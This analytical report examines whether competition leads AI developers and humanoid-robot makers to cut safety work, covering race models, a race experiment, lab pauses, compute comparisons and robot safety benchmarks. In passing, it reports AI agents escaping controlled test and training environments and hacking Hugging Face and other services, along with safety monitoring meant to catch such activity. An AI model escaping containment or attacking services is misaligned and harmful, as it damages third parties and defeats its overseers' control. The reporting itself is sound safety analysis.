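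The tradeoff probably depends on the kind of safety work. Training an agent to follow instructions also makes it a better product. Removing hacking material from the training data, as Moonshot did, could make the model somewhat worse at coding. Testing for dangerous capabilities doesn't have to make the model worse, but it can delay the release.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, show what happens when the teams in Armstrong's race promise to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose the winner gives away half, and the teams consider the donated money 40 percent as bad as a disaster, compared with 50 percent for money a rival keeps. If there is no disaster, winning is now worth 0.8 and losing 0.55. A leader with the same 0.2 lead can then choose a safety level of 0.64 instead of 0.4, because the runner-up has less to gain by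 cutting its precautions.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) covers the other extreme, where the winner gets nearly everything. In that case, a greater risk of catastrophe deters no one from racing and widens the range of conditions in which competitors deploy an AI system even though they expect to end up worse off. Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, find that a high enough risk makes firms slow down. The difference comes largely from what second place is worth. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms make profits as long as there is no disaster, so both have something to protect. If losing the race is as bad as a disaster, the firm that is behind has nothing to protect and will take any chance of winning.

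In late 2026 many AI developers could succeed commercially without leading the race, as investors' support for Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot showed. A developer can plan to stay in business from second or fifth place if it expects AI to become very good at human work and then level off. If it expects the winner's AI to keep improving itself far beyond that point, it has more reason to treat second place as ruin, and in these models it would take much greater risks to avoid coming second.

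## Do developers cut safety work when they race?

Some developers probably do cut safety work when they race, but nobody has measured how much. In the most relevant laboratory experiment, players took more risks after a rival did. But every player had a rival, so the experiment couldn't show whether competition itself made people take more risks. American developers shortened tests and loosened promises in 2025 and early 2026, but later in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some of their models while the race was still close.

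### A race game with 338 players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) studied 338 people recruited online. The researchers paired them and told each player to run a company developing a technology against one competitor.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Each player also earned 1 point that round if both chose Safe, or 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so games averaged nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they were tied.

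Choosing Unsafe also raised a player's risk of a setback, which wiped out all their points if they had won or tied. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a player who chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20 percent risk.

Under these rules, a player could expect roughly the following number of points from a nine-round game.

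| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe once, against a rival who is always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

A player who chooses Unsafe once against a careful rival wins the race by half a step and takes the whole prize, so a small shortcut is very tempting even in the riskiest group. The game also spares losers from setbacks, even if they took risks.

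The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but the two groups behaved almost identically. They also expected a separate test of each player's appetite for risk to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not. They added the 10 percent group later.

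The findings about racing come from a further analysis that the researchers hadn't planned, covering 2,888 decisions from the second round onward. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous choice. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. An increase of that size would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent.

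The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers excluded each player's first choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the researchers estimated that each step of lead instead raised the odds by roughly a fifth. Earlier contest experiments, which the researchers review, give the idea more support, since participants often took more risk when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize.

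The researchers also simulated a population of players who copy whichever strategies earn the most. With a maximum risk of 10 percent, always choosing Unsafe did best. At 60 percent, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90 percent it was to start with Safe and then copy the rival. The simulation matched the real players best when it included a lot of random behavior, so it suggests an explanation for their choices but doesn't test it.

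Nobody played the game without a rival or with a smaller prize, so it provides no direct evidence that competition reduces safety. It provides better evidence that people in a race copy a rival's carelessness, although the researchers warn against treating this pattern as cause and effect. Setbacks in the game hurt only the player who took the risks, but a real AI accident could hurt millions of people outside the race. That might make a real company more careful than the players, or less careful because most of the harm would fall on others.

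### Shorter tests and looser promises

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models for dangers. It had allowed months in earlier years. One person told the newspaper that testers had six months to examine GPT-4, and another said they discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation.

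This is the most direct report of a race shortening safety tests, because it comes from people who did the testing. But it relies on unnamed sources, and both explanations could be true. Automated tests can cover in a day what used to take people weeks, but they are less likely to find a danger that nobody has thought of yet.

That same month, OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards its most dangerous models need. OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

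Players in the experiment behaved similarly when they switched to Unsafe after a rival did. The clause shows that OpenAI expected it might one day want to cut safeguards, but not that it ever has. One reasonable argument for the clause is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm once a rival has released a model that helps people build weapons, since criminals can use the rival's model. But if every company has such a clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

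Anthropic had promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), arguing that a pause by one developer might not make the world safer if others carried on. This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's clause because a company founded on concern about AI risk gave up its firmest commitment and cited competition as the reason. But it shows only that Anthropic withdrew a promise, and by the end of the year the company had delayed a model anyway.

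### Chinese release dates

Chinese developers released 16 new models in September 2026. That pace leaves little time for outside testing. Zhipu, for example, allowed three days for it before publishing GLM-5.2's weights in June.

But a fast pace doesn't by itself show that anyone has cut safety work. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, and two more models on November 9, and it tests its main models for the risk of severe harm. A large developer can test one model while it trains the next. The release count would be more useful alongside the number of days each model spent in testing, but Chinese developers rarely publish that number.

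Moonshot's decision to publish Kimi K3 on schedule in July, despite the model's weak safeguards, is better evidence. The company may have feared losing attention to DeepSeek or Alibaba. It may also have thought that weak safeguards were normal for an open-weight model, in which case it would have kept to the date even without rivals.

### OpenAI slows down after an accident

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company also slowed down because of early evidence that its next model, Astra, might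 reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI paused frontier training for two weeks even though it was behind commercially, which suggests that falling behind doesn't always make companies careless. Its revenue from April to June was $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* ("OpenAI slams on the brakes and suspends frontier training for two weeks").

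However, the accident had changed its incentives. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits, new laws or lost customers, so slowing down may have been the best commercial choice as well as the safest one. 刘 also reports that some online commenters suspect companies might use safety to excuse a disappointing training run. Outsiders can't easily tell such an excuse from a real safety concern.

OpenAI also moved much of the work to other models instead of stopping it. In the week after it put Astra into a more secure environment, the number of GPUs (the chips used to train and run models) assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the number assigned to other classes rose by 17.2 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. If Astra had been using about 23 percent of the GPUs beforehand, the total number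 in use would have stayed the same. The most dangerous model still got less computing power, as a safety measure should ensure, but OpenAI gave up less work overall than the 59.2 percent drop suggests.

Anthropic said in August that it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By early September, it had also paused some training after incidents involving its own agents. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the summer's open letter from AI company employees, which both companies had endorsed. One of these people, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, hoped the companies would act next time "before there's any absurd loss of control events".

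OpenAI paused again in September, when another agent escaped from a training environment. On November 30 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the second pause had come "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI didn't quantify that cost. By early December it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models in the world.

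Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI can become relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They want to measure progress with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and to base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. They want shared rules because they think careful companies would otherwise fall behind. But they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit.

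OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also credits competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. The company therefore wants to set limits on the race rather than end it. OpenAI would benefit if its competitors had to stop at the same limits, so it has a stake in claiming that caution puts a company at a disadvantage. The claim is still plausible, since the leading American companies are only months apart.

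### Anthropic's six-week delay

Also on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He described the delay as proactive rather than a response to an incident. It came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

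This is the best evidence that a leading developer can slow down during a race. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic had a three-month lead over an American rival, a full six-week delay would use up almost half of it. The same delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a six- to twelve-month lead over Chinese developers.

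*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make its models more capable to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens in the months before. Moving this many skilled people is a real sacrifice because they no longer do the work that keeps Anthropic in the lead, whereas a company can announce a delay it would have needed anyway.

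The slowdown was only partial. Amodei wrote in a footnote that smaller-scale research had continued and would make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Anthropic also promised not to use a newly trained frontier model for capabilities research during its first 14 days, whereas Amodei wants the law to require more than 60. He may have chosen the shorter period because no competitor has to wait at all. If so, the difference roughly shows how much the race reduces caution, but Anthropic called the 14 days experimental and may simply have wanted to start with a short period.

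Competition might also make companies safer. Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He doesn't name any of the practices or companies, so the claim is hard to check, but the mechanism makes sense because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers.

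Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence to set this example, and that its racing pushes others to race too. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can still set an example from second place, though with less influence. Anthropic has less reason to stay in front if a company in second place can do nearly as much good.

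### How much does safety cost?

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a late 2025 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. Alexander put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test published models, at $5 million and $15 million. He assumed that a large company would pay $25 million for similar work because its salaries are higher. He expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most 0.1 percent. People at AI companies told him that extra staff, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1 percent.

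Other safety work takes much more computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. According to 刘, the system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If a quarter of a company's computing power went to monitored work, the system would add 5 percent to the company's total computing needs, far more than Alexander's figure for tests. OpenAI told customers it wouldn't bill them for the monitoring.

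Given these numbers, racing explains some gaps in safety work better than others. A developer under pressure has an obvious reason to postpone monitoring or avoid a six-week delay. It is harder to see why a race would lead a well-funded company to skip a basic hacking test, unless the company feared a bad result would force it to delay the release.

### Can America slow down while China races?

American opponents of AI safety rules often argue that the rules would let China win. Alexander replied that the rules under discussion would cost too little to matter. He assumed that the United States had ten times as much computing power for AI as China. If safety rules raised the cost of training by 2 percent, American developers could train models about 9.8 times as large as China's, rather than ten times. He thought a tenfold advantage was worth one or two years, so at the same rate a 2 percent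 increase would set American developers back by about three to six days.

Decisions about chips matter far more. Alexander used projections from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, in which the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips. Continued smuggling would reduce that to ten times, and allowing Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China would reduce it to about twice. He also thinks safety rules could help the United States by making it harder for Chinese spies to steal model weights. His argument is a strong answer to complaints about testing and reporting laws, but it doesn't settle whether the United States can slow down for months without giving up too much of its lead, because he was writing before the leading companies proposed that.

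In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China. A leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which he thinks would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The American developer could therefore match its counterpart's research with less than a third of its own computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

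Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run many more copies of them. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and the United States has nine, and each country spends half a unit on research. The United States then has 8.5 units left for running AI in businesses and the military, 17 times China's 0.5. If three American companies each spent as much on research as all of China, the ratio would still be 15.

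Parrack adds that racing may not even be faster. By October 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and the company had notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents. A steadier pace might have avoided some of this, though it's hard to know how much, since OpenAI could have had similar accidents anyway.

The weak point in this argument is that the advantage in computing power has produced only a small lead so far. By Alexander's rule, a tenfold advantage should put American models one or two years ahead, but Epoch AI estimates that the average gap is only about seven months. Chinese developers have made up some of the difference by learning from American models and papers. Parrack expects computing power to matter more as AI does more of the research, and he wants American companies to slow down and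 use the extra time to protect their secrets. Better security would help against theft, but it wouldn't stop Chinese developers from reading published research or training on the answers of public models. They would also have less to copy, though, if American companies slowed down.

The argument also depends on American policy. Parrack considers two possibilities that would make slowing down riskier. Export controls could fail, or China could pool its computing power when American companies couldn't. The American government would therefore have good reason to keep the controls if it wanted its companies to slow down, but the controls also make Beijing suspicious of American calls for restraint.

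In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project thinks the American lead is far too short, because he expects that making superintelligent AI safe would require slowing down for many years. He agrees with supporters of racing that the United States can't do that alone, but he wants American developers to pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, while the government negotiates a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would have American developers continue as slowly as they could without losing.

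Which of these arguments applies depends on how long safety work takes. Competition with China is a poor reason to skip tests that take a few days. The American lead in computing power is probably large enough to allow a delay of several months, as long as the export controls hold. A delay of several years would almost certainly require an agreement with China.

### Separating racing from other causes

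Racing, disbelief in the danger, a lack of rules and a shortage of safety staff can each lead developers to publish few safety tests. To separate their effects, we would need to see what happens when competition changes and the other conditions don't.

A rival's surprise release would be a good opportunity to see whether racing makes developers cut safety work. Suppose a developer has planned four weeks of testing when a competitor launches a better model. If the developer then cuts the testing to one week, racing is the likely cause, especially if internal messages show managers overruling the testers. But if the developer had planned no tests at all, the rival's launch can't explain why there were none. DeepSeek V4 may be such a case, since the company's researchers reportedly had time to spare.

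Researchers would also need figures that companies rarely publish, such as how many days each model was tested, how many people worked on safety, and what share of the computing power they got. Both totals and shares matter, because a company in a race might double its safety staff while tripling the rest of its staff, leaving safety with more people but a smaller share of the company.

Anthropic's delay is also a chance to see how its American rivals respond to caution. If they bring forward their next models or shorten their tests before January, that would suggest that companies take advantage of a competitor's caution. If they announce similar delays without having had an accident themselves, Amodei's "Race to the Top" would look more plausible. In a simpler laboratory experiment, the researchers could have some people play the same game alone, against a fixed target instead of a rival,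 and see whether they choose Safe more often.

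## How does competition in robots and world models affect safety work?

Robot makers have a stronger reason than chatbot developers to prevent ordinary accidents, because a robot can visibly injure a customer. This encourages them to work on force limits, emergency stops and safe batteries. So far, it seems to have led to less work on whether the AI model controlling the robot's arm moves it safely, and a rush to sell robots could leave that work further behind. We have no figures for what any robot maker spends on safety, so our evidence comes from standards, benchmarks and research papers.

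### How a robot learns to act

A robot's policy is the program that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and produce commands for the robot's joints. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest model of this kind in November.

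A world model predicts what the robot's cameras would see after a given movement. Developers combine the two in different ways, but a typical sequence looks like this:

1. The developer starts with a model trained on text and images from the internet, which can already recognize a cup and understand the instruction.
2. People steer robots by remote control through thousands of tasks. The recordings pair each camera image with the movement the person chose, and the developer trains the policy to choose the same movement.
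3. The developer trains a world model on similar recordings and on ordinary video. Given an image and a movement, it learns to predict the images that follow.
4. The policy practices inside the world model. It tries a movement, the world model generates the result, and the training process rewards attempts that finish the task.
5. On the real robot, the policy proposes a short series of movements. Some systems run several candidates through the world model and pick the one with the best predicted result. A simpler controller then drives the motors, and the cycle starts again with a new camera image.

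### From a wrong prediction to a wrong movement

Suppose a robot has to carry a kettle past a mug and compares 1,000 possible paths. The kettle would hit the mug on 500 of them, but the world model wrongly predicts that 1 percent of those, or five paths, are clear. The robot may well choose one of the five, because the shortest route often runs through where the mug is. A world model that is almost always right can therefore cause mistakes fairly often, because the robot looks for the path with the best predicted result, and some of the best predictions are wrong.

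The robot can correct the mistake if a new camera image arrives in time. But if it needs a fifth of a second to look and choose again, an arm moving at one meter per second travels 20 centimeters in that time. Long predictions are less reliable because each step builds on the last. If every step had an independent 1 percent chance of a serious error, only about 37 percent of 100-step predictions would be free of them.

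A policy can also fail without a world model. It was trained to copy recordings of skilled people, who rarely drop things, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. Once an object slips, the robot may be in a position that none of the recordings covered.

Using the world model for testing creates a different problem. Simulated tests are cheap and don't break robots, so a company in a hurry has a reason to rely on them. But a world model trained on recordings with no children in them may never generate a child. Suppose a child reaches into a real robot's workspace once every 1,000 working days, and the robot injures the child half the time. A million simulated days could pass without an injury, while 10,000 real robots would injure about five children a day. Running the simulation longer wouldn't help. If the company also trained the policy in that world model, the policy never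 learned to look out for children, and the test can't reveal this.

### Who is competing?

China's latest five-year plan makes embodied AI a target industry, as Brookings notes. In June 2026, the industry ministry and the state assets regulator called for more than 10,000 humanoid robots to be in commercial use before 2027, according to China Economic Review's *China targets 10,000 commercially deployed humanoid robots by end-2026* (2026). In August, the state planning agency promised to build training grounds for robots and encourage work on world models, according to Yicai's *国家发改委谈机器人产业* (2026). It also promised to help companies test reliability and safety, as part of a plan to get robots into use faster.

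Sources disagree on how many humanoid robots the industry sells. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three counts for the first half of 2026. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives a fourth, and *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports the highest.

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide |
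| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 worldwide |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 worldwide, with more than 19,000 attributed to China |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | More than 30,000 by Chinese makers |
| Head of a Chinese national industry body | More than 40,000 from China, or 97 percent of the world total |

The organizations counting humanoids probably define the term differently, since some of these robots have wheels or are half the height of an adult. The Chinese industry groups also have a reason to count generously. *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (2026) reports that in October the industry ministry predicted China would produce more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that Counterpoint had counted only about 38,000 shipments worldwide by the end of September, so the ministry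 is either using a much broader definition or expecting a very large increase in the last three months of the year.

Two Chinese companies dominate by any of these counts. Yang (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%*, reports that AgiBot shipped about 9,700 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, or 43 percent of the world total, and Unitree shipped more than 7,000, or 31 percent. Three other Chinese makers, Galbot, UBTech and Leju, together had about 12 percent. All other makers, including Tesla and Figure, the best-known American ones, shipped about 3,000 robots.

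But robot shipments are a poor guide to who has the best AI. Graylin thinks China has a large and lasting advantage in hardware, but that weaknesses in software, training and handling objects hold its robots back. Google DeepMind competes in these areas by supplying models for other companies' robots. In a pilot at Mercedes-Benz, a humanoid running DeepMind's models picked and packed parts with 96 percent success, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

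The two leading Chinese humanoid robot companies, AgiBot and Unitree, have money to spend. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that AgiBot's revenue for the first half of 2026 was close to 2 billion yuan ($300 million), almost double the total for all of 2025. Unitree, which has listed in Shanghai, made a profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.8 billion in the first nine months. With a profit margin of 21 percent, Unitree can afford a safety team, even if its smaller rivals cannot.

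Fortune's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025) reports that the planning agency warned in November 2025 that more than 150 rival companies were making very similar humanoids, which could flood the market and squeeze out real research. In August 2026 the agency again warned against a blind rush into robotics. Graylin saw more than 200 robotics firms at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026. Attendees told him the industry was in "involution", a Chinese term for competition so intense that everyone works harder for less. They expected many of the companies to fail or merge within one or two years.

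Competition in such a market can easily crowd out safety research, because customers can't see it in a demonstration. A company that expects to disappear within two years has little reason to worry about later lawsuits or to prepare security updates for robots it has already sold. Unitree was the only Chinese maker that Graylin considered able to support its robots worldwide, with replacement parts for up to two years.

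Price cuts could affect safety too. Unitree expects its costs to fall by around 80 percent over time. Much of that should come from automating assembly, which was still about 80 percent manual. But it would also be tempting to save money by leaving out spare sensors and backup processors, which matter only when something else breaks. There is no evidence that Unitree has done this.

### What the robots do all day

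The danger also depends on where the robots work. According to Counterpoint, more than 60 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research, education and data collection. About 19 percent worked as guides and shop assistants, 13 percent in manufacturing and 5 percent in warehouses.

In the third quarter, most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public places. AgiBot has more than 300 robots at a theme park in southern China and 100 in ASDA supermarkets, where they work as shopping guides for more than ten hours a day. A factory can fence off a robot and train its staff, but a robot in a theme park is among untrained visitors, including many children, so it has to make many more decisions on its own.

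### Machines, networks and judgment

Robot safety includes three kinds of work, often done by different engineers.

| | What can go wrong | Usual protection |
|---|---|---|
| Machine safety | The robot hits someone too hard, or falls on them | Limits on force and speed, padding, an emergency stop |
| Cybersecurity | An intruder takes control of the robot or watches through its cameras | Encryption, access controls, software updates |
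| Safety of the model's decisions | The robot gently hands a child a hot pan | Training, refusals, a check of the plan before moving |

Machine safety is the oldest of these, but humanoids make it harder. A fixed factory arm can stop by cutting power to its motors. A two-legged robot that does the same may fall over, so it needs a way to stop that keeps it upright or lowers it safely.

The hot pan example shows why force limits aren't enough. The robot has moved slowly, touched nobody and completed its task, so no sensor in its arm would register anything unusual. Detecting the danger requires a model that can predict that a hot pan could burn a child.

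*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind combines these protections. The model checks whether an action makes sense before starting it, and simpler lower-level systems can act to avoid a collision. The separate layers help because the collision system can still work when the model has misinterpreted the scene. But the collision system wouldn't help with the pan, because nothing collides. The company was also building automated attacks to find weaknesses in its robot models.

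Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety. Fewer covered cybersecurity, standards, or social and ethical questions. This count of academic papers doesn't show how companies divide their budgets. Companies themselves might struggle to separate safety spending from other spending, because making a robot's joint more sensitive to contact improves both its safety and its ability to handle fragile objects.

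### Testing a robot's judgment

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether AI models recognize physical danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes version 2.0, which has three parts.

In the injury test, a model reads 319 scenarios. For each, it judges how badly someone might get hurt and whether a proposed action would eliminate, reduce, increase or not affect the chance of injury. In the video test, it watches 287 clips, each labeled by five people. It decides whether the person on screen is at realistic risk, then names the last moment when a humanoid could have stepped in to prevent the injury. The constraints test gives the model images and a particular robot's limits, such as how much it can lift, and measures how often the model breaks those limits.

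The injury and video scenarios draw on an American database of injuries treated in hospital emergency departments, so they reflect accidents that really happen and not just the ones researchers find easy to imagine. But these injuries happened when there were almost no humanoid robots, so the database can't contain many of the new accidents that robots will cause, such as a 60-kilogram machine losing its balance on a staircase.

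The timing score also has a weakness. It averages the size of a model's errors, so an answer one second too early counts the same as one a second too late. A robot that acted a second late would arrive after the injury, which is worse than the annoyance it might cause by acting a second early. Two models with the same score could therefore protect very different numbers of people.

*ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying autonomous robots, summarizes the benchmark's findings as three gaps. Models recognized danger better in text than on video. None reasoned well enough about the limits of a specific robot's body. Smaller models that fit on a robot did worse than large ones running in a data center. A robot often has no time to wait for a distant computer, so it has to rely on the smaller model, which is more likely to misjudge the danger.

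A model with a perfect score on the 287 clips could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1 percent. When a test finds no failures in n independent trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If 10,000 robots each met one such hazard a day, a 1 percent failure rate would mean about 100 misjudged hazards daily.

Google DeepMind added a test called ASIMOV-Agentic when it released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. *ARC* welcomes the test but argues that testing the model doesn't certify the whole robot or determine what the robot should be allowed to do at a particular site. A policy that is safe in a locked warehouse at night might be dangerous in a nursery. Google DeepMind has since published an open benchmark that tests whether robot models resist deliberate misuse.

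Testers also face a shortage of examples, because nobody can ethically film robots hurting people. *ROBOSHACKLES* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with real robot recordings from a dataset called DROID. Its software identifies what is in a scene, edits a hazard into the image, writes a description of how the scene should unfold, and generates a video from it. This produced 12,000 clips for training and 1,200 for testing, in six categories of harm. The tests check whether a model anticipates the danger and refuses before it moves.

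Editing hazards into images partly makes up for gaps in a simulator, such as a lack of children, because researchers can add what is missing by hand. But they can only add hazards they have thought of, and the video generator might get the physics of an accident wrong. A model could also learn to spot signs of editing instead of the hazard.

Chinese researchers are involved in this work. The University of Science and Technology of China, for example, contributed to ROBOSHACKLES. Robotics may therefore be repeating the pattern seen in chatbots, in which research institutions in China publish tests that the leading companies could run but don't report. The evidence is weaker than for language models because nobody has counted robot makers' safety disclosures the way SemiAnalysis counted those of chatbot developers.

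### Standards arrive early

China is writing rules for humanoid robots while only tens of thousands of them exist. In August 2026 the industry ministry (MIIT) proposed setting at least 100 key standards by 2028, covering performance, testing, safety and ethics, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). By October, regulators had approved six standards, including one on how robots perceive their surroundings, as Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports. The perception standard's code marks it as recommended, so companies don't have to follow it.

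Nine planned standards for humanoid robots would be mandatory. According to Stan (2026), in *Humanoid robot ethics standard*, they would cover electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic interference, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording, management of the whole machine, and ethics. They are at a very early stage. In *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), MIIT gave the public one week to comment on the plan to draft them.

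The ethics standard has attracted the most attention. It would require robots to identify themselves as robots whenever they are switched on, and to get a user's agreement before intimate physical contact. They would need a one-touch control to turn off their emotional mode, and would not be allowed to encourage people to depend on them emotionally. Each robot would carry a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators could trace an incident to the company responsible.

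AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech are helping to draft it. They know what a robot can do and what a safeguard costs, but they also have an interest in rules they can already meet. UBTech, for instance, has launched a consumer brand that sells robots for emotional companionship at home. Competition might also give large makers a reason to support strict standards, since the cost of compliance could drive some of their 150 competitors out of business.

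Most of the nine subjects concern machine safety, cybersecurity or privacy. None is specifically about whether a model recognizes danger before the robot moves, although the ethics standard could touch on this through its rules for algorithms. Officials know how to measure a charger's temperature or the force of a moving arm, but to measure a robot's judgment they would first need a test they trust, and the existing benchmarks are too small and too new to provide one.

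Europe has a similar gap. Its new Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027, but Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that none of five international standards meant for humanoids and other legged robots had been published when a recent industry guide reviewed them. Makers will have to meet the law's general safety requirements without the detailed guidance that usually explains how.

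### Do visible injuries make companies careful sooner?

We should expect robot makers to work on accidents earlier than chatbot developers worked on severe misuse, because harm done by a robot is easier to trace. If a robot breaks someone's arm, people nearby can see which machine did it. The victim can sue, the buyer can cancel its order, and a video can reach millions of people the same day. If a criminal plans an attack with an open-weight model, the victim may never learn which model it was.

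China's rules fit that expectation. The government is already planning compulsory mechanical and electrical standards for humanoids, while the rules for chatbots, which have far more users, still don't require a dangerous-capability evaluation. But visible injuries may not be the cause. Governments have regulated the wiring and moving parts of machines for generations, so officials could be applying an old routine to a new product. They have no such routine for how robots make decisions, so regulating that just as quickly would suggest that visible injuries do matter.

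Robots also produce evidence about ordinary accidents quickly. Suppose a maker wants to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its robots seriously injure someone less than once in a million working hours. By the same 3/n rule, it needs about three million hours without such an injury. A fleet of 10,000 robots working ten hours a day would reach that total in 30 days, but the public would be exposed to the risk during the test.

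The same method is almost useless for catastrophes. Thirty days without an incident, or even a thousand, can't show that a model will never help someone make a pathogen, and a single case could do enormous harm. Engineers who are used to learning from accidents may find it hard to take seriously a danger that has to be prevented the first time.

Liability has limits in robotics too, because some companies in a crowded industry have too little money to compensate someone for a serious injury. Early buyers in entertainment may also care more about how well a robot dances than about how it behaves when a toddler grabs its leg, at least until the first serious accident.

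### Does frontier safety lose attention to robots?

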